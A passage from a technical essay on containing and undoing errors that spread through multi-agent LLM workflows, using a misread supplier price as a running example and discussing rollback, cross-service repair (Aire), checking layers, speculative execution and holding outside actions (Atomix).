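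Suppose the supplier replies that the parts left an hour ago. The company releases the reservation and now has parts that cost 10,500 euros. If C had already offered the customer a corrected price of 11,500 euros, based on parts at 15 euros and the cancellation fee, the company would lose 1,500 euros instead of making 1,000. It would have to accept the loss or correct the quote again.

A cancellation that times out is harder, because B doesn't know whether the order still stands. B can safely repeat the cancellation, because the request names one particular order, and can ask for the order's status. B shouldn't confirm the second order on the assumption that the first has been cancelled. If that assumption is wrong, the company will have bought 1,000 parts for 18,000 euros. If the reservation is about to expire and the supplier still hasn't answered, a person should probably decide whether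 to risk having no parts or twice as many as the company needs.

RAC would handle a failed compensation badly here. In its published pseudocode, the rollback returns an error as soon as one compensation fails, without undoing the earlier actions in the log. Suppose the rollback started with the quote, the latest action, and could not withdraw it because the customer had accepted. RAC would report the failure and stop before reaching the order, which the company could still have cancelled that evening. A better rule would hold back only the compensations that depend on the failed one and run the rest.

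### When another organisation has to do the undoing

The supplier may also have acted on the order. For example, its purchasing agent may have ordered steel to replace the stock. The manufacturer can't restore the supplier's agents to an earlier state, and the supplier has no such control over the steel company.

*Asynchronous intrusion recovery for interconnected web services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) presents Aire, a system for recovering after an attacker changes something in one web service and other services copy or act on the change before anyone notices. As with agents, the damage spreads through requests that look normal, and an administrator finds the origin later.

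Each service that takes part runs its own copy of Aire, which logs requests, responses and database accesses, and keeps old versions of the data. It also gives every request and response an identifier that both services store. When an administrator marks a request as bad, the service restores the data that the request affected and re-runs the other requests that may have depended on it. If this shows that the service sent something wrong to another service, it sends a repair message with the identifier of the original. The message asks the other service to do one of four things:

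- replace an earlier request with a corrected one
- delete an earlier request
- carry out a request that should have been made at some point in the past
- replace an earlier response with a corrected one

The receiving service repairs its own data in the same way and sends further repair messages if necessary. In the example, B's company would ask the supplier's service to delete the order. The supplier would then re-run its own purchasing without that order, find that it hadn't needed the steel, and ask the steel company to delete the steel order.

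In Aire, each service repairs itself straight away and queues messages for services it can't reach. Aire has no central coordinator, because separate organisations wouldn't all trust one. A coordinator would also have to wait for offline services, so an attacker could stall the repair by adding their own server that never responds.

A service can also refuse a repair. Aire shows it the original request and the proposed repair, and the service applies its own rules. A supplier could accept deletions until it ships the goods and reject them afterwards. If the sender no longer has the right to ask for the repair, for instance because a user's login has expired, the repair waits until the user logs in again. Agents will presumably run into this often, since someone may withdraw an agent's access after finding a mistake. *Always-On Agents* surveyed 435 works and found none that tests whether a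 system can undo a tool's effects once the authority behind them has lapsed.

Repair stops at any service that doesn't run Aire. Aire notifies the administrator, who has to fix the problem by hand, and anything the error reached through that service stays unrepaired.

While repair messages are on their way, some services have the corrected history and others still have the old one. To keep this from causing new errors, Chandra and colleagues propose that a repair should look like something an ordinary user could have done at that moment through normal requests. Suppose a stored value is "a", an attacker changes it to "b", and a program reads "b". After the repair, the program reads "a". This is harmless, because another user could have changed the value back. But if a service guarantees that it never removes anything from its list of past versions, the repair can't delete "b". The service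 has to keep the old history and start a second branch with the corrected one.

Chandra and colleagues also argue informally that the repairs eventually finish. Each repair leads only to repairs of later messages, so the corrections move forward in time until they reach the present. This requires a re-run to repeat exactly everything the repair doesn't affect, so Aire records anything random. Without a recording, an agent's re-run could also change earlier messages, and the corrections might never stop.

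In 2013, Chandra and colleagues knew of no serious attack that had spread through connected web services, so they built four realistic ones to test their recovery system, Aire. Aire recovered from all four. Adapting each existing application took fewer than 100 lines of server code. Running Askbot, a program for question-and-answer websites, with Aire took 19% to 30% more processor time and 6 to 9 kilobytes of storage per request.

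These were attacks on data, which a service can restore from an old version. Deleting an order from a steel company's database doesn't restore steel that has already been cut. For agents, the more useful part of Aire is probably the repair message, which gives the supplier the order's identifier and the correction, and leaves the decision to the supplier. An agent could email the same information, but someone at the other end would then have to work out what depended on the order.

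### When people have read the message

Aire doesn't cover errors that spread through a person's web browser or through what the person remembers. *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) does address what people have already seen. It describes an email server whose operator can undo mistakes and software faults, even if people have been using their mail in the meantime. After the operator repairs the system, the server replays the users' logged actions. During the replay, it tracks differences that people outside the system could notice and compensates for them. The prototype slowed the server only slightly and could store days or weeks of the log on a single disk.

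Suppose a faulty filter lets a fraudulent invoice into someone's inbox. The operator repairs the filter and replays the day's mail, and the invoice now goes to the spam folder. The mailbox is now correct, but its owner has already read the invoice and may be looking for it, or may have paid it. Moving the message silently would confuse the owner. A note explaining what changed and why lets the owner decide whether to call the bank.

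Brown and Patterson controlled the mailboxes, but C's quote is in the customer's mailbox, so all the company can do is send a note. The same is true of any information that someone outside the company has read. A correction may be enough if the only harm is a false belief, but if the reader has acted on that belief, the correction can only start a negotiation.

By accepting the quote, the customer probably also made it binding. The database researcher Jim Gray (1981) used contracts to explain what it means for a transaction to commit. He wrote that a contract can be annulled only if it was illegal to begin with, and that any other adjustment takes further compensating transactions, which may include going to court. Some legal systems, however, also release a party from a contract if it made a mistake so obvious that the other side should have noticed. But 12 euros was a plausible price, so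 none of the agents noticed the mistake, and the customer had even less reason to.

C's message should therefore refer to the quote the customer accepted, explain that the company misread the price of a part, and offer a choice, such as paying 11,500 euros or cancelling free of charge. C needs its record of the original email to do this. Otherwise the customer could have two offers and no way to tell which one counts.

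The customer might refuse both, and the company might then decide that keeping its word is worth 500 euros. Then the quote stands and needs no compensation. It also stops being an orphaned action, because somebody who knew the right price decided to honor it. The harness should record that decision and link it to the quote. Otherwise, the next search for actions based on the 12-euro price will find the quote again, and the harness will try to withdraw it.

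## Limiting the spread before an error is found

R's wrong price reached three other agents in the 23 minutes before the check found it. In a larger group, it could reach hundreds in the same time. Designers can slow the spread by checking messages before they are delivered, making agents wait for each other, or holding back orders and emails. Each of these measures makes every run slower or more expensive, including the many runs that contain no error.

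### How spread grows with the delay

Suppose an agent with an error passes it on once, to $k$ new agents in the next round of messages, and checks stop a share $p$ of those messages. Each affected agent then affects $k(1-p)$ others on average, so the expected number newly affected in round $n$ is

$$(k(1-p))^n$$

With $k=2$ and no checks, the error reaches 2 agents in the first round, 4 in the second and 256 in the eighth, for a total of 510. If checks stop half of the bad messages, each affected agent passes the error to one other on average, and the expected total after eight rounds is 8.

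| Bad messages stopped | Total after 4 rounds | After 8 rounds | After 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 510 | 8,190 |
| 25% | 12 | 74 | 386 |
| 50% | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose each agent writes to $k$ others and checks stop a fraction $p$ of bad messages. If $k(1-p)$ is above 1, the expected number of bad messages grows rapidly until the error is found, but if it is below 1, the expected total stays small however late the discovery. To keep it below 1, the checks have to stop more than $1-1/k$ of the bad messages, which is half if each agent writes to two others and 90% if each writes to ten. Having each agent write to one other instead of two limits the spread as much as a check that stops half of the bad messages, but some agents may then lack information they need.

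These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. With $k=2$ and half of the messages stopped, the checks have a 25% chance of stopping the first two messages, so that the error never spreads. The error also has a 30% chance of still spreading in the eighth round.

The average delay can be misleading too. If half of all errors are found after 4 rounds and half after 12, the average delay is 8 rounds, but the average spread without checks is 4,110 agents, compared with 510 if every error were found after 8 rounds. Delays in the Who&When runs were similarly uneven.

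The formula assumes that no agent receives the error twice. In a group of 20 agents, this assumption soon fails, and the formula then overstates how many agents the error reaches but understates the risk to each. If a check stops each bad message with probability one half, an agent that receives three of them from different agents has an 87.5% chance of accepting at least one.

Xie and colleagues allow for repeated exposure. In their model, $s_j$ is the probability that agent $j$ holds the error, and $\beta$ is the chance that one message passes it on. An agent without the error picks it up in the next round with probability

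$$1-\prod_j (1-\beta s_j)$$

where $j$ runs over the agents that write to it. An agent that holds the error drops it with probability $\delta$ per round. A small error grows at first if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where $\rho(A)$ is a measure of how densely the agents are connected (the spectral radius of the table of who writes to whom). It equals $k$ if every agent writes to $k$ others. The simple formula corresponds to $\beta = 1-p$ and $\delta = 1$, since it assumes that agents pass an error on only once. In a pipeline that never sends anything back, $\rho(A)$ is zero and the condition never holds, but an error can still travel all the way down.

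When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real groups of agents, $\delta$ was between 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped an error unprompted. Checks therefore have to be much more effective. With $\delta$ at 0.025 and two recipients per agent, they would have to reduce the chance of passing the error on to 1.25% per message.

In another experiment, the first agent's instructions included an outdated notice about a data source. In five of six toolkits, every agent came to rely on the notice, even where some agents were assigned to review the others' work. In a manager-and-helpers group built with LangGraph, an error that started with the manager reached every agent, while one that started with a helper reached an average of 9.7% of agents.

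### Checkers with the same blind spots

The formula also assumes that the checks are independent. Suppose the checks still stop half of all bad messages on average, but they all miss the same one error in five. They must then stop 62.5% of the messages carrying other errors. After eight rounds with $k=2$, an error that every check misses has reached 510 agents, while any other error has reached 2.7 on average. The overall average is 104 agents, compared with 8 if the checks were independent and stopped the same share of messages.

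Checkers can miss the same error because they run on the same model or because they all lack the same evidence. Twelve euros is a plausible price, so a checker that sees only the agents' messages has no reason to object, and ten more like it would help very little. One checker that opened the supplier's page could catch the error. The problem is older than language models. A NASA report (1983) on recovery blocks, which test a program's result and try another version if it fails, includes a separate analysis of correlated faults.

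### Barriers

One kind of barrier is the conversation, which Randell and Xu describe as a closed exchange with a joint test. Suppose R and A start one at minute 11, just before A asks for the price. They exchange m3 and m4, and A can't write to B until both pass the test. If the test fails, both return to minute 11. Neither then has a message that the other hasn't sent, so there is no domino effect, and B and C never see the price.

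The choice of members affects what the test can detect. A test of R and A together can compare A's figures with the page R read. A test of A and B can only compare A's figures with B's order, and those agree. The main drawback is waiting, because the fastest agent can't leave until the slowest has finished. Also, if the single test misses the error, every member can carry it out of the group at the same time.

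LangGraph has part of this arrangement. It runs a group in steps and saves the shared state at the end of each step, so restoring that state doesn't cause a domino effect. But LangGraph doesn't test the state it saves, so the wrong price would be in the next checkpoint. Its checkpoints also don't hold back outside actions until related work is final, as Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix*. To turn a step into a barrier, a developer has to add a test and make later agents wait for it.

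A group that passes a test might commit and delete its older checkpoints, which can prevent a rollback that someone needs later. Mezzina, Tiezzi and Yoshida (2023) give an example in *Checkpoint-Based Rollback Recovery in Session-Based Programming*. A customer of a video service commits after seeing the price of a film, then chooses high definition. The service then commits, which replaces both its own checkpoint and the customer's. If a test clip plays badly, the customer can no longer go back and choose standard definition.

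Their remedy is a program that checks the planned messages and commits in advance and rejects plans in which this could happen. Both sides must write down the possible exchanges beforehand, which is hard for agents that choose their own steps. The program also guarantees only that whoever asks for a rollback can return to their own last checkpoint. After a silent error, that checkpoint may already contain the error, so a group of agents should keep older checkpoints even after passing a test.

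### Checking every message

Xie and colleagues built a layer that sits between agents and checks messages without changing who writes to whom. It works as follows:

1. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
2. It lets through claims that the record supports and blocks claims that contradict it.
3. It treats the rest as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it forwards them with a warning or looks for evidence first.
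4. If it blocks a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of attempts, it removes the claim and sends the rest.

The researchers tested the layer by planting false claims in groups built with three toolkits. In the table, a clean result is one that doesn't contain the planted claim. The last two columns give averages over runs whose results were both clean and usable.

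| Method | Clean results | Clean and usable | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Layer, uncertain claims forwarded with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Layer, uncertain claims from central agents investigated | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Layer, all uncertain claims investigated | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |

Checking only the claims of central agents, such as managers and those that write summaries, is almost as effective as checking every agent's claims and uses about half the tokens. This fits the finding that errors spread furthest when they start with the manager.

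Detecting errors without blocking them barely helped. With checks on but blocking turned off, only 3.1% of results were clean, compared with 2.2% with neither checks nor blocking, and the runs used nearly five times as many tokens. Blocking can also be too strict. Two existing safeguards kept 79% and 76% of results clean, but mostly by preventing the agents from finishing, and only 11% and 16% of results were both clean and usable.

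The layer's evidence was a collection of facts that the researchers had compiled. In the example, the layer would treat R's price as uncertain because it was a new claim. Investigating it would help only if the layer could look up the supplier's real price. If the layer wrongly recorded 12 euros as confirmed, it would pass later messages that repeated that price and block any that gave the correct one. The operator would have to withdraw the confirmed claim before sending a correction.

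### Running ahead of a check

Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025), who built *Sherlock*, found that checking a single output could make a task take up to 28.9 times as long and cost up to 53.2 times as much. To save time, Sherlock lets later agents start working from an output while a check runs in the background. If the check rejects the output, Sherlock rolls those agents back and gives them the corrected version.

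Agents may run ahead only as far as they can get before the check finishes. If $D_l$ is the set of agents $l$ handoffs downstream, $t_j$ is the time agent $j$ takes and $v$ is the time the check takes, then $d$ levels may run ahead when

$$\sum_{l=1}^{d} \max_{j \in D_l} t_j < v$$

Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and each agent takes 4. Two levels of agents can finish in 8 seconds, but a third would need 12, so it has to wait for the check. If each agent writes to two others, six agents (two, then four) work from unchecked output. An error that the check catches can therefore affect at most six agents, and the harness can identify them. This limit doesn't apply to errors the check misses, which spread as they would without a check.

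The expected waste is the chance that the check changes the output, multiplied by the cost of the work that ran ahead:

$$(1-m)\sum_j (c_j^{\text{run}} + c_j^{\text{check}})$$

If two agents start work before an earlier output has been checked, and each costs 3 cents to run and 2 cents to check, then 10 cents are at risk. If the check has an 80% chance of leaving the earlier output unchanged, the expected waste is 2 cents. For tasks that involved calling tools, some checkers left only 10% to 13% of outputs unchanged, and at 10% the expected waste would be 9 cents. The user can set a limit on this cost.

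On collections of instruction, mathematics and programming tasks, running ahead cut the average time for all agents to finish by 51.4%, 53.4% and 62.9%, respectively. The time until the checks were also finished fell by only 21.9%, 30.6% and 48.7%. The smaller saving is what matters for an agent like B, which shouldn't place an order based on an unchecked price.

When a check rewrites an output for instructions or tool use, Sherlock keeps the downstream work instead of rolling back if the old and new versions share enough words in the same order, as measured by ROUGE-L. Given one pair of equivalent answers and one pair of non-equivalent answers, ROUGE-L ranked the equivalent pair higher 83% of the time for instructions and 88% for tool use, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was only 56% for code and 35% for mathematics, so Sherlock always rolls back after a rewrite in those two cases.

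Word overlap would also be a poor test of R's message, because "The part costs 12 euros" and "The part costs 21 euros" share four of their five words. As with lazy cancellation, comparing the price itself would be safer.

Users may only have the budget to check some steps. Ro and colleagues planted faults in more than 100 workflows and found that faults in the last agent did the most damage, followed by those in the first, because later agents often corrected mistakes made in the middle. Sherlock therefore checks the last agent, then the first, then those that combine the most inputs. In the example, a budget for two checks would cover C and R, but not B. The experiments measured damage to the final answer, so a group whose middle agents spend money needs to give those agents higher priority.

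### Which steps may run early

Rolling back an agent that ran ahead wastes some computation, but it can't recall an email. Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, considers agents that start even earlier, using a guess at what the previous agent will produce. A step may start early only if it meets at least one of three conditions:

- It has no outside effects, like a search.
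- Repeating it with the correct input overwrites the first result instead of adding a second one.
- The harness can hold its outside effect until the guess has proved right.

If none of these holds, the step has to wait, no matter how likely the guess is to be right. A can start its analysis early, but B can't place an order early unless the harness holds the order. Overwriting isn't safe for B because the corrected order might go to a different supplier.

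For steps that meet the conditions, Fareed weighs the time saved against the computation at risk. If $P$ is the chance that the guess is right, $V$ the value of the time saved and $C$ the cost of running the step, it should start early when

$$PV-(1-P)C \ge (1-\alpha)C$$

The operator sets $\alpha$ from 0, which favors saving money, to 1, which favors saving time. In one of Fareed's examples, the time saved is worth 5 cents and the step costs 1.65 cents. With a 40% chance that the guess is right, the expected gain is about 1 cent, so the step starts early if $\alpha$ is 0.5 but waits if $\alpha$ is 0. Fareed tested the method only on synthetic numbers.

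Fareed compares the guess with the previous agent's actual output, so this check can miss silent errors. If A guesses 12 euros and R then reports 12 euros, the guess counts as right and the harness releases any effects it was holding, although the real price is 21 euros.

SpecAgent, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, adds a review by a larger, stronger model. A small model does the work and runs searches and lookups immediately, but it must stop before its first action that changes anything. The large model then reviews the latest steps, keeps those before the first mistake, and replaces the faulty step. On simulated customer service for a shop, SpecAgent solved 87.7% of tasks, compared with 80.4% for the small model alone and 88.6% for the large model alone. SpecAgent took 54% as long as the large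 model alone.

When the large model also reviewed every reply to the customer, or every batch of lookups, tasks took 2.5 to 3 times as long and the success rate fell. For a single agent, it makes sense to concentrate reviews on actions that change something, because the harness can delete a bad lookup from the agent's history. In a group, an agent can send the result of a bad lookup to other agents, and removing it from their histories then requires a cascading rollback. A review of B's order would catch R's misreading only if the reviewer could see the page R had read.

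### Holding outside actions until earlier work is final

Atomix, a system by Mohammadi and colleagues, separates carrying out a tool call from making its effects permanent. It groups related calls into a transaction and records everything the transaction reads or changes. It holds emails and other irreversible actions until the transaction commits, and reports them to the agent as queued. It carries out reversible actions at once and compensates for them if the transaction fails.

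To decide when a transaction can commit, Atomix numbers pieces of work in order. Each resource, such as a file or an account, has a marker called a *frontier*, which moves up to a number only when all lower-numbered work on that resource has finished. If a transaction $T$ has the number $e(T)$, it can commit when

$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T)$$

for every resource $r$ that it read or changed. If another transaction has changed something that $T$ read, Atomix cancels $T$ and runs it again. Suppose B had read the price from a shared file and someone corrected the file while Atomix was holding B's order. Atomix would drop the order, and B would start again from the correct price.

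Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for reasons such as a failed step or an outdated read. Atomix sent none of them, and in a companion test it sent all 500 valid emails. A system that relied on compensation sent 400 of the invalid emails, and one that restored checkpoints and retried sent 200. Two other designs also sent none, but needed more code for each tool.

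The result depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the emails, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. In the example, Atomix would have placed B's order immediately unless someone had labelled it irreversible, because it classes refundable purchases as reversible at a cost and carries them out without delay.

Atomix adds only about 8 microseconds per step. Waiting for earlier work causes more delay, which Atomix limits by tracking each resource separately. In a test, agents doing unrelated work never had to wait for each other. With a single lock for the whole group, 64 agents waited an average of 2.4 seconds per task.

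Holding an action can also mislead other agents. If B's order is in a queue, C shouldn't tell a customer that the parts are on order, so C's email has to wait too. Atomix releases the two actions one after the other, so if the second fails, the first may already be impossible to undo.

The main limitation for silent errors is that finished work can still be wrong. R finished with the price at minute 18 and A finished its analysis at minute 22, so Atomix would not have held B's order at minute 28. In a separate test, Atomix was given 22 transactions with wrong content and committed all of them. With a content check added before the commit, it committed none.

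### How long a hold must last

Suppose the harness instead holds every outside action for a fixed time. If an error is found $D$ minutes after it occurs, and an agent acts on it after $a$ minutes, a hold of $H$ minutes stops the action only if

$$H > D-a$$

In the example, $D$ is 23 minutes. B placed the order 11 minutes after R's misreading, so only a hold of more than 12 minutes would have stopped it. C sent the quote 16 minutes after the misreading, so a hold of more than 7 minutes would have been enough. A ten-minute hold would have stopped the quote, but the order would still have gone out at minute 38, two minutes before the check found the error. A hold that ends before the error is found only delays the mistake, and it delays every sound action by the same amount.

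Holding an action longer has diminishing returns if most errors are found quickly and a few take very long to find. Suppose one order in 100 contains an error, a bad order costs 1,500 euros to fix, and one more minute of holding gives a 5% chance of finding the error in time. That minute is worth $0.01 \times 0.05 \times 1500 = 0.75$ euros per order. If delaying an order by another minute costs more than that, the harness should release it.

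Holding an action, however long, doesn't help if the error would be discovered only as a result of that action. If the company would have noticed the wrong price when the supplier's invoice arrived, holding the order would delay the invoice too. The error has to be checked for during the hold, using evidence that the agents haven't already misread. For instance, B could ask the supplier to confirm a total of 6,000 euros for 500 parts before the harness releases the order. The supplier would reply that the total is 10,500 euros, and the company would discover the error before it bought anything or sent the customer a quote.
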